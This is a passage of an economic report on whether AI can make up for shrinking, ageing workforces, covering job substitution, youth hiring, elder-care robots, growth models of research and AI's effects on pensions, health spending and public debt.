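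AI does almost twice as much work as the missing people would have done, but most of it is office work. Health, care and farming are still 40 workers short, and can fill those jobs only if a quarter of the surplus office workers change occupation. The surplus would be smaller if customers bought more office work because it was cheaper.

### Which work AI can do

A measure published by the OECD (2026) compares what AI can do now with what each occupation requires. AI comes closest in routine information processing and administration, and is furthest away in work that needs judgement, responsibility and an understanding of other people. The gap is also larger in physical work that is hard to standardise. Office and administrative support has the smallest gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.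 The OECD does not intend the measure as a forecast of job losses, since a machine that can do a job may still cost too much or need a regulator's approval.

AI could also affect the work of some age groups more than others. In *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, Christophe André and Matthias Schief use the OECD's survey of adult skills (PIAAC) to estimate workers' exposure to AI by age, counting both work that AI could automate and work that it could help a person do better. Total exposure is highest in the middle of working life and lower for younger and older workers. The differences are smaller among people with the same education, occupation and country, so the pattern partly reflects the different jobs that people do at different ages.

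Exposure to automation alone falls with age rather than peaking in mid-career, and US data are consistent with this. Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025), in *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, find that a larger share of older workers than of younger ones have jobs that AI is likely to complement. For example, lawyers and legal assistants are both highly exposed, but AI is more likely to help lawyers and replace legal assistants, according to the classification in the Pension Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers*.

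AI agents can replace junior workers more easily than experienced ones, which helps countries that are short of young workers but does less to fill the jobs of people who retire. An accountancy firm that cannot find a trainee may be able to use an AI agent instead, but AI is much less able to replace a hospital ward manager who retires after 30 years.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

AI could also reduce the number of people in work, adding to the loss of workers it would need to make up for. The evidence for this is strongest for people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month, and finds no sign of mass displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the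 fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

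Firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more. The losses were greatest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, judging by users' requests to Anthropic's Claude models. Employment was flat or rising where people use AI to complement their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, than at the tacit knowledge they pick up through practice.

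Several critics doubt that AI is the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring by technology firms, remote work and disruption from the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap when they leave out technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work. But the gap shrinks when they allow for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of AI's effect.

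Evidence from a longer period gives more reason for caution. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) examines what happened in earlier downturns to the industries that are most exposed to AI today. It compares workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, in exposed industries and in others. The table gives the estimates as percentages.

| Period | Young workers' employment in exposed industries, relative to older workers and other industries |
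|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | −15% |
| 2008–09 recession and aftermath | −18% |
| 2021–22 to the end of 2025 | −16% |

Young workers' relative employment in these industries fell about as much twice before, without generative AI. In those earlier episodes, exposed industries cut jobs for both age groups, but in the recent fall the estimate for older workers is slightly positive. The gap is also larger than usual for a period without a downturn. In a second dataset, the relative fall is 12%, or 2% when Meng and Chen weight every occupation and state equally.

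AI plausibly explains some of the weakness in youth employment, but no one can yet say how much. The European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of it to a cooling economy and a long-standing skills mismatch, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

If firms do hire fewer beginners permanently, the number of experienced workers will fall slowly. Suppose a profession takes on 100 people a year, each of whom stays for 40 years, and then cuts its intake by 19%. Ten years later, it still has as many people with at least ten years' experience as before. After 20 years it has 6% fewer, and after 40 years 19% fewer. AI may be able to do experienced people's work by then. If it can't, the profession will be short of the workers whom AI is least able to replace.

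### Earlier exits by older workers

Older workers may also leave work sooner. *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (Sanzenbacher, 2026) uses a US government survey that interviews the same people a year apart. It compares how many workers aged 55 and over had stopped working by the second interview, before and after ChatGPT's release. Each occupation has a score from 0 to 100 for how well AI can perform its tasks.

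Before ChatGPT's release, older people in jobs more exposed to AI tended to have longer careers, partly because the work was less physical. An exposure score 18 points higher was associated with a 0.55-percentage-point lower chance of stopping work within a year. After the release, that difference shrank by 0.50 percentage points. The next table shows the model's predictions for six occupations.

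| Occupation | Stopped work within a year, before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% | 1% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% | 4% |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% | 9% |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% | 16% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% | 22% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% | 28% |

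About 22 more of every 1,000 accountants and auditors aged 55 and over now stop working each year than before. This is a loss for an ageing country only if they do not find other work. Aides are still more likely than programmers to stop working, so the caring jobs that are hard to automate also lose their older workers faster.

Sanzenbacher told AARP, an organisation for older Americans, that people are leaving work because "they don't want to learn this whole new thing", but the data only partly fit that explanation. For each 18-point increase in exposure, moves into unemployment, where people are still looking for work, rose by 0.28 points. Moves into retirement rose by only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Many of these people seem to have lost their jobs, although some may give up looking and retire later.

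The estimates are early, and some of the effects are statistically significant only by a loose standard. Cuts to government research may have hit the same occupations, which would make AI's effect look larger than it is, while the boom in AI start-ups may be hiding some of the damage. AI could also lengthen careers by making work more productive or more interesting. When personal computers spread, some older workers retired early to avoid them, but those who were comfortable with them tended to work longer. Whether older staff get help with AI therefore matters a good deal for governments that count on later retirement to ease labour shortages.

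### Elder care

Elder care is the hardest test of the substitution argument, because ageing both reduces the supply of carers and increases the need for them. Orderlies, who move patients and help them wash and dress, score 4.2 out of 100 for exposure to AI in Sanzenbacher's data. Only two of the listed occupations, both in mining, score lower.

A carer's job includes several kinds of work, and software can do only some of them.

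| Work | What could do it |
|---|---|
| Care records, staff rosters, billing | Software |
| Watching for falls at night | Sensors and software, with a person nearby to respond |
| Lifting, washing, dressing, help with the toilet | A person, or a robot that is safe around frail people |
| Noticing distress, coaxing someone to eat | Mostly a person |

Suppose that carers in a nursing home spend 20% of their time on records. Ten carers then provide as much hands-on care as eight who do no paperwork. If software halves the paperwork, nine carers can provide slightly more than that, so the home can manage with one vacancy. If software does all of it, the home can manage with two. Even a far more capable AI agent couldn't cover a third vacancy unless it had a body, because the remaining work is physical.

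Japan has been trying to use robots in care work for longer than most countries. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied Japanese nursing homes, using regional differences in robot subsidies to separate the effect of the robots from the characteristics of the homes that buy them. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less difficulty keeping staff. The three economists later found that the link with staffing was strongest for monitoring robots, which can alert staff when a resident gets out of bed.

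These robots seem to have made carers' jobs easier to bear, so that fewer people left, but they did not take over the jobs. Keeping more staff helps a home with vacancies. However, if homes that buy robots also employ more people, robots will not reduce the number of carers a country needs.

The anthropologist James Wright came to a less favourable conclusion in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), after watching a Japanese care home try out a lifting robot, a robotic seal and a small humanoid that led exercises. Staff had to move, set up, clean and supervise the machines, which added to their work. They soon stopped using the lifting robot because it took too long to wheel from room to room. Both accounts can be true, because a sensor above a bed needs much less attention than a machine that staff have to wheel around.

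The robots in both accounts predate today's AI, so they are a poor guide to what a new robot could do. In February 2025, a team at Waseda University in Tokyo demonstrated a 150 kg humanoid robot that could roll a person onto their side. Shigeki Sugano, the project's leader, told Reuters that it would be ready for care homes and hospitals around 2030 and cost at least 10 million yen. Progress in AI since then could bring that date forward. But the OECD's 2026 measure shows a large gap in physical work that is hard to standardise, and a robot that lifts frail people must pass safety tests that a chatbot does not. Private homes are harder for robots than care homes and hospitals because they have stairs, narrow bathrooms and pets.

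### Moving office workers into short-staffed jobs

AI doesn't need to do care work if people who would have worked in offices become carers instead, much as Karp expects them to become technicians. In the invented economy, only 40 people would have to switch to care work.

Young people are the most likely to move to work that AI can't do, since someone choosing a first job has no seniority to give up. In the payroll data, jobs for workers aged 22 to 25 grew by 10% in the occupations less exposed to AI and shrank in the exposed ones. We would expect this if young people were making that move, but the data don't show whether the people who missed out on office jobs took the new ones. Total employment in this age group still fell by about 2%. Ageing countries are also short of young people, so they would need people in mid-career to move too.

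Such moves are rare. At around age 45, only 7% of workers change job and 3% change occupation, according to OECD figures covering 29 countries. Pizzinelli and Tavares find that US workers aged 55 and over change employer, industry and occupation less often than younger people. An unemployed young graduate takes just under three months to find a job, and an older one takes about two months longer. These figures are for men between 2010 and 2019, before generative AI. Mobility is also low partly because people who like their jobs stay in them, and they might move more readily if they lost those jobs.

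Pay is a harder obstacle to overcome. Among the older workers in Sanzenbacher's study, those in jobs with above-average exposure to AI earned $1,410 a week, compared with $869 in the less exposed jobs. A move between the two averages would mean a 38% pay cut, although part of the gap exists because more people in the less exposed jobs work part-time. Many displaced workers may prefer to look for a lower-level office job. In May 2026, 76% of applications for entry-level jobs in the United States came from people with at least three years' experience, according to data from the job site Indeed in *The Capability Transfer*. These people may not have applied because of AI, but they are competing with beginners for a shrinking number of jobs.

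Retraining can work. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of US programmes that train low-paid people for particular industries, including health care and information technology. The programmes raised earnings by more than a tenth. But they screened applicants carefully and succeeded by moving people into better-paid work, whereas an accountant who retrained as a carer would usually earn less.

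Displaced office workers have one advantage in retraining, because educated people are more used to it. According to the OECD, 54% of adults with a degree in its member countries take part in adult learning, compared with 19% of those who did not finish upper secondary school. Older workers often have less access to training, and many employers are reluctant to hire them.

The speed of the change also matters. Economists advising Kevin Warsh of the US Federal Reserve warned that white-collar workers may experience a "China shock", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). The term refers to the loss of US factory jobs to Chinese imports. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2016 that wages stayed low and unemployment stayed high for at least a decade in the hardest-hit places. Warsh's advisers also told him that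 firms' use of AI is still "wide but shallow", which may allow more time to adjust.

An ageing country has a better chance than those factory towns did, because almost every town needs carers. But care employers would have to offer better pay or conditions to attract office workers. Even a large raise could still leave carers earning less than accountants, and in many countries taxpayers would cover much of the cost.

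## Whether AI can replace missing inventors and researchers

In many economic models of long-run growth, living standards rise because people discover new ideas. If these models are right, AI would have to make up for missing researchers as well as missing workers.

### Why ideas depend on population

Economists call ideas non-rival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. If a population doubles, it needs twice as many tractors to keep each farmer equally well equipped, but every farmer can still use the same tractor design. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of useful ideas, not the number per person, and a larger population can make everyone richer by discovering more of them.

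Ideas also cross borders, so a single shrinking country doesn't have to replace its own missing inventors. Japan, for example, can use an American design. The problem arises if the combined population of the countries that produce ideas is falling.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what would happen then. The calculation starts from an idea production function, an equation that relates the growth of knowledge to the number of researchers and the existing stock of knowledge:

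growth rate of knowledge = α*N*/*K*^β

*N* is the number of researchers, and *K* is now the stock of knowledge rather than physical capital. α measures how productive researchers are, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. If β is 3, then when knowledge doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. Jones treats everyone as a possible inventor, so in this model *N* is the whole population.

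Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2% a year by which US income per person has grown over the past 75 years (cited in Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*). The rest came from better education, better use of people's talents and a rising share of people doing research. None of these can keep rising for ever, but a country with few researchers can still offset a falling population for a while by training more.

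### The ceiling on knowledge

Suppose that the number of researchers shrinks at a constant rate η. If *N*₀, *K*₀ and *g*₀ are today's researchers, knowledge and growth rate, the path of knowledge follows in three steps:

1. After *t* years, *N*₀e^(−η*t*) researchers remain, so knowledge grows at the rate α*N*₀e^(−η*t*)/*K*^β.
2. Multiplying both sides by *K*^β and adding up over time gives (*K*^β − *K*₀^β)/β = α*N*₀(1 − e^(−η*t*))/η.
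3. Today's growth rate is *g*₀ = α*N*₀/*K*₀^β, so dividing by *K*₀^β gives (*K*/*K*₀)^β = 1 + (β*g*₀/η)(1 − e^(−η*t*)).

As time passes, e^(−η*t*) falls towards zero, and knowledge approaches a ceiling:

highest possible *K*/*K*₀ = (1 + β*g*₀/η)^(1/β)

A workforce that shrinks by 1% a year will do only as much research in its entire future as today's workforce would do in 100 years, so there is a ceiling on knowledge. If knowledge initially grows by 2% a year and β is 3, the ceiling is (1 + 3 × 2)^(1/3), or about 1.9 times today's level. Living standards therefore stop rising while the population dwindles, which Jones calls the Empty Planet result.

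The table compares this example with three others. All start with growth of 2% and a β of 3, and knowledge starts at 1.

| Number of researchers | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | None |
| Stays constant | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | Slows towards zero |
| Grows by 1% a year | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 0.33% a year |
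| Grows by 6% a year | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | 2% a year |

Over one generation, missing researchers matter far less than missing workers. In the earlier 30-year example, the workforce shrinks by 26%, but knowledge ends up only about 3% lower than it would have been with a constant number of researchers. Most of the slowdown in the first row would happen even with a constant population, because research becomes harder while the number of researchers no longer rises. The Empty Planet is more a problem for the next century than for the next few governments. Almeida and colleagues write that on Jones's figures growth would reach zero in 85 to 250 years, but Jones gives those times for knowledge to get *halfway* to its ceiling when the population declines by 0.5% a year.

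Economists disagree about β. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated it at about 3 for the United States. Klüppel and Knott found no sign that ideas are becoming harder to find, and suggested that research has become less productive for other reasons, such as how companies organise it. If β were zero, the ceiling in the example would be 7.4 times today's knowledge instead of 1.9 times.

Waiting too long may also be risky. In a version of Jones's model where people choose how many children to have, even the best population policy cannot restore lasting growth if society does nothing until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year. In the example above, growth would take about 130 years to fall that far, which leaves plenty of time to find out whether AI can do the research.

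### Adding AI researchers

Jones acknowledges that AI could keep living standards rising while the population falls. In the idea production function, AI researchers would add to *N*. For knowledge to grow at a steady rate, *N* and *K*^β must grow equally fast, so if effective *N* grows at rate *n*, long-run growth is *n*/β. If β is 3, sustaining 2% growth requires the research workforce to grow by 6% a year. No human population can grow that fast for long, but the number of AI systems might.

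Adding copies of the same AI system may not increase research output proportionally, because the copies are likely to try similar ideas. Human researchers already duplicate one another's work to some extent. In one of Jones's calibrations, doubling the number of researchers raises the output of ideas by only 68%.

The effect of AI also depends on how quickly its supply grows. Almeida and colleagues present a formula, again from Jones's work, in which AI does a share *a* of research and the amount of AI grows in line with the economy. New ideas then raise output, which pays for more AI research and partly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In effect, β falls to β − *a*. But if β is 3, even complete automation lowers it only to 2, which raises the ceiling in the example from 1.9 to 2.2. The ceiling would disappear only if AI researchers became cheaper or more capable much faster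 than the economy grows.

### Three models from 2024

Almeida and colleagues built three models to test whether AI could cause explosive growth, which they define as 30% a year or more. The models differ in how AI helps researchers.

| How AI helps | Growing population | Shrinking population |
|---|---|---|
| It rules out dead ends, so extra researchers add more | Growth of knowledge accelerates without limit | Growth of knowledge collapses |
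| AI and general knowledge each make research on the other more productive | General knowledge grows by 1.6% a year if the population grows by 1% | General knowledge shrinks by 1.6% a year if the population shrinks by 1% |
| It helps researchers find and combine existing ideas | Knowledge grows by up to about 15% a year | Knowledge shrinks by up to about 3% a year |

The last two rows give long-run rates from simulations based on US data. The negative rates can't be right, because they would mean that knowledge shrinks, and in all three models research only adds to it. The equations imply that growth would fade towards zero, as in Jones's model.

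Almeida and colleagues conclude that explosive growth would require unlikely combinations of assumptions, but an ageing country needs much less growth than that. When they simulate the second model using official projections of US population, general knowledge is still growing by 2.6% a year at the end of this century. AI gives growth a large early boost that takes decades to wear off. If better algorithms also make further algorithms easier to find, growth in this model can become explosive even while the population shrinks.

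Two of their assumptions are now outdated. They noted that no AI had yet made a fundamental contribution to theory, which is no longer true. They also set aside artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do all the work people do, as science fiction. In their models, AI helps human researchers but never counts as one, so the number of researchers must eventually follow the population. No AI system can yet do everything a researcher does, but AI agents now do enough research that tying the number of researchers to the population is too strict. Without that constraint, the second model gives a much more hopeful result. General knowledge would grow by 2% a year if the effective number of researchers, human and AI, grew by only 1.25%.

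### Research tasks that still need people

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects AI to speed up growth only gradually, because of bottlenecks he calls "weak links". A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but people still have to decide which one to do and which hypothesis to test.

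In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti work out how much such tasks matter, with an assumed elasticity of substitution of only 0.3 between tasks. The next table applies their equations to research, assuming that AI does part of the work instantly and for free, and that all tasks matter equally. The last column gives the ceiling on knowledge when the population shrinks by 1% a year.

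| Share of research AI does | Speed of research if freed researchers do nothing else | Speed if they move to the remaining tasks | Ceiling if they move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 16 |

AI's effect on research depends heavily on whether scientists who no longer have to write code can run more experiments instead. Even if they can, a one-off increase in speed raises the limit on knowledge but does not remove it. Lasting growth requires AI to keep taking over more of the remaining work. If freed researchers move to the tasks AI can't yet do, knowledge could keep growing by 2% a year as long as the share of research left to people halved about every 14 years. That pace would be hard to sustain for a century, but it is far slower than an intelligence explosion.

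Jones and Tonetti also model a feedback loop for the whole economy. Higher output pays for more research, which improves machines, which take over more tasks and raise output again. Their measure of the loop's strength, Φ, is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when total output rises by 1%. If Φ is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and long-run growth still depends on population growth:

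long-run growth = Φ*n*/(1 − Φ)

Here *n* is the population growth rate, so growth does not last if the population shrinks. If Φ is above 1, growth can accelerate even when the population is constant.

Φ is 0.95 if machines keep improving at the pace they have in US private business as a whole, and 2.06 if they all improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 in the slower case, but approaches 10% by 2040 in the faster one. Both simulations assume that the population grows by 1% a year, so they overstate growth for a world whose population is shrinking.

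A Φ of 0.95 is too close to 1 to settle whether growth will keep depending on population. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT when machines had taken over particular tasks, and a small error in those estimates could push Φ above 1. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that even their faster case is too cautious, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he expects automation to come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to their views on weak links. Historical data can't resolve that dispute if AI can do tasks that no earlier machine could.

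### What AI has discovered so far

The clearest evidence that AI can produce important ideas comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

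People posed both problems and recognised their importance long before AI solved them. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams also simplified and strengthened a proof by an internal Anthropic model. But choosing a problem takes much less time than solving one that experts have failed to solve for decades, so AI has taken over much of the labour in this kind of research.

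AI is also speeding up its own development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

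The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

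Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. One doubling isn't enough evidence to tell whether it will, especially as METR thinks causes other than AI helped start the acceleration in late 2025. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Even the present pace matters for the substitution argument, because it suggests that the effective number of researchers in at least one field is growing much faster than any human population could.

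### From proofs and code to experiments

Mathematics and software suit AI partly because a computer can quickly check a formal proof or run a program's tests, without waiting for anything in the physical world. But a new drug has to work in cells, then in animals, then in patients, and AI cannot shorten a five-year trial to a week.

Suppose a drug takes three years to design and seven years to test. If AI did all the design instantly, development would still take seven years, and a team could develop only about 43% more drugs in the same time. AI could do more by choosing better candidates. If it raised the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many successful drugs on average, without running any faster.

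AI can also replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which laboratories used to work out one at a time. It learned to do this from the many structures that laboratories had already measured, so fields without such data will need new experiments first. Almeida and colleagues mention a Google system that reportedly discovered 2.2 million new materials, but somebody still has to make and test a material before a factory can use it.

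Automation can add to the work in a laboratory. In a 2023 study of bioscience, Barbara Ribeiro and colleagues found that researchers spent more time checking and standardising data, and preparing and supervising robots. More capable AI agents may take over the data work, but loading samples and repairing machines will need better robots.

National output depends on progress across many fields, so a breakthrough in one may barely raise it. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at most if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 or lower. Their calculation leaves out how software helps people do research in other fields.

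If AI doubled the speed of research in every field while the number of human researchers shrank by 1% a year, output per worker after 30 years would be about 17% higher than without AI, or roughly 0.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. If AI doubled the speed of only a quarter of research, the gain would be about 5%. These rough estimates come from the idea production function. They exclude the work AI does outside research, and would be larger if research kept getting faster.

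Some of the benefit might not appear in GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that AI research could matter more for health than for economic growth, by speeding up progress against diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. A treatment for Alzheimer's would reduce the need for carers, who are among the workers AI agents are least able to replace. But if people lived longer and still retired at the same age, pension costs would rise.

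## Whether AI growth can pay for pensions and health care

Pension and health care costs rise as a population ages, even if AI does all the work that retired people used to do. Whether AI can help cover those costs depends on how much of its output governments collect in tax and how much public spending rises as the economy grows.

### How output becomes tax revenue

Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits and other income from capital. Leaving aside taxes on spending:

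tax revenue = (tax rate on wages × wages) + (tax rate on capital × capital income)

In the hypothetical economy below, the government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. A tenth of the workers retire, and AI then earns its owners one and a half times what those workers earned. All other wages and profits stay the same.

| | Before | Workers retire, no AI | Workers retire, AI takes over |
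|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 540 | 540 |
| Capital income, including AI's | 400 | 400 | 490 |
| GDP | 1,000 | 940 | 1,030 |
| Tax revenue | 240 | 222 | 235.5 |
| Tax revenue as a share of GDP | 24.0% | 23.6% | 22.9% |

With AI, GDP is 3% higher than before the retirements, but tax revenue is almost 2% lower. Wages are taxed at twice the rate of capital, so income from AI would have to reach 120, twice the wages it replaced, to bring revenue back to 240.

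The workers in this example were retiring anyway, so the government is still better off with AI doing their jobs than with the jobs left unfilled. If AI replaced people who would otherwise have kept working, the government would lose the tax on their wages and might also have to support them.

*Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), from the UK's official budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, puts the average effective tax rate at 46% on wages and 27% on profits. In one scenario, AI reduces wages and salaries from 40% of GDP to 20% by 2075–76. GDP stays the same, but tax revenue falls from 38% of GDP to under 35%. The economy would have to be about 11% larger to bring in the same revenue.

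Some of the income may also end up where the government can't tax it. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out that the profits may go to AI companies based abroad and consumers may receive part of the benefit as lower prices or free services. They simulate an average OECD country in six scenarios. Over ten years, total tax revenue is roughly flat in the best case and 15% lower in the worst. After subtracting the cost of supporting displaced workers, revenue in the worst case is 28% lower. In these scenarios, AI replaces people who wanted to keep working, so the results probably overstate the loss for a country where AI mostly fills vacancies.

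### Pensions that rise with wages or prices

Faster growth makes pensions easier to pay for only if pensions grow more slowly than the economy. The cost of a pension system relative to wages is:

pension cost ÷ total wages = pensioners per worker × (average pension ÷ average wage)

If pensions rise in line with wages, growth doesn't change the ratio of the average pension to the average wage, so the cost of pensions as a share of total wages depends only on the number of pensioners per worker. Growth does reduce pensions relative to wages if they rise only with prices.

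The US Social Security system combines the two methods. A new retiree's pension reflects wage growth up to retirement, then rises only with prices. The table compares the methods for a pension that starts at half the average wage and lasts 20 years, if wages grow by 1% or 2% a year faster than prices.

| How pensions rise | Average pension after 30 years, wage growth of 1% | Average pension after 30 years, wage growth of 2% |
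|---|---|---|
| With wages | 50% of the average wage | 50% |
| With wages until retirement, then with prices | 45% | 41% |
| With prices only, including for new retirees | 37% | 28% |

In the earlier example for South Korea, a pension worth half the average wage would require a 50% tax on wages by 2066. If pensions kept pace with wages, the tax would still be 50% however fast AI raised wages. With US-style pensions and wage growth of 2%, it would be about 41%, because older pensioners would fall further behind workers.

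The UK's basic arrangement is more generous. Under the "triple lock", the state pension rises each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%. The Office for Budget Responsibility projects that its cost will rise from 5% of GDP in 2030–31 to about 9% in 2075–76, or to about 7% if the pension rises only in line with wages.

If all of AI's gains went to the owners of capital, wages would not rise, and neither would pensions linked to wages. Pensions would then become cheaper relative to GDP, but a tax on wages would bring in no more money to pay for them. To raise more, the government would have to tax profits.

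Health care costs are harder to hold down. If AI makes accountants more productive and their pay rises, hospitals have to pay nurses more to keep them, even if each nurse treats no more patients. The Office for Budget Responsibility expects UK public health spending to rise from 8% of GDP to 13% over the same period, partly because productivity grows more slowly in health care than in the rest of the economy.

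### Three models of the US budget

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects that US federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Its projection already includes a small gain from AI. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate what would happen if AI raised total factor productivity faster than the CBO assumes and Congress didn't change its policies in response.

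| Extra productivity growth a year | Who receives the extra income | Fall in the number of workers | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 175% of GDP |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | None | 136% |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth | None, or 2% | 126% |
| 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 6% | 126% |
| 1 point | Workers and owners of capital in the richest fifth | 6% | 81% |

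In the first AI scenario, GDP is 16% higher after 30 years than it would otherwise have been, and debt is 39 percentage points lower. Of those points, 30 come from public spending growing more slowly than GDP, 7 from the combined effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt, and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP.

That saving depends on spending growing more slowly than GDP. The spending that Congress sets each year, on defence, science and transport for example, would fall from 6.1% of GDP to 4.5%, although it has shown no trend relative to GDP for at least three decades. Retirees' incomes would fall further behind workers'. If all spending kept pace with GDP instead, the saving would shrink from 39 points to about 9.

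Debt falls further when the richest fifth receive all the extra income, because they pay on average 25.9% of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6% for all households. This assumes nothing else changes, but voters might well demand more redistribution.

The last two rows show how much the tax rate on capital matters. When all the gains go to owners of capital, Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of 15%. They estimate that the government would collect about 10% of the income from new investments and 28% of the income from existing assets and unusually high profits, then reduce the average, 19%, to allow for tax evasion. By 2056, the extra output from AI is about a quarter of GDP, so taxing it at 15% instead of 25.9% costs the government nearly 3% of GDP a year. As a result, the scenario with twice the growth from AI reduces debt no further than the one above it.

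In these two scenarios, extra investment fully makes up for the 6% of workers who lose their jobs. This is close to the outcome described in the substitution argument, except that the workers are displaced instead of retiring. Even so, when the gains go only to capital, debt is 25 points higher in 2056 than today.

Higher interest rates also reduce the benefit of growth. Companies borrow to build data centres and power stations, which pushes rates up and raises the government's costs when it refinances its debt. Dynan and colleagues assume that rates rise by about as much as productivity growth. If rates didn't rise at all, debt in the first AI scenario would be another 12 points lower.

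Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, look only ten years ahead and assume a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity. They find that such a rise could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%, although elsewhere in their summary they put the cut at about 5 percentage points. But five side effects of AI could cancel more than half the gain, and Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives figures for four of them.

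| Side effect | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Longer lives | 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036 |
| Fewer people in work | 6 million fewer workers by 2036 |
| Income shifts from wages to capital | No separate figure |
| Higher interest costs | About $60 billion by 2036 |
| An AI arms race | Over $350 billion in extra defence spending over ten years |

Cutting the deficit from 6% to 2% of GDP would be worth $2.2 trillion in 2036, so side effects would have to cost more than $1.1 trillion to offset more than half of that. The effects on interest and defence total roughly $100 billion a year, so nearly all the loss would have to come from longer lives, lower employment and lighter taxes on capital. These are also the effects that matter most to an ageing country.

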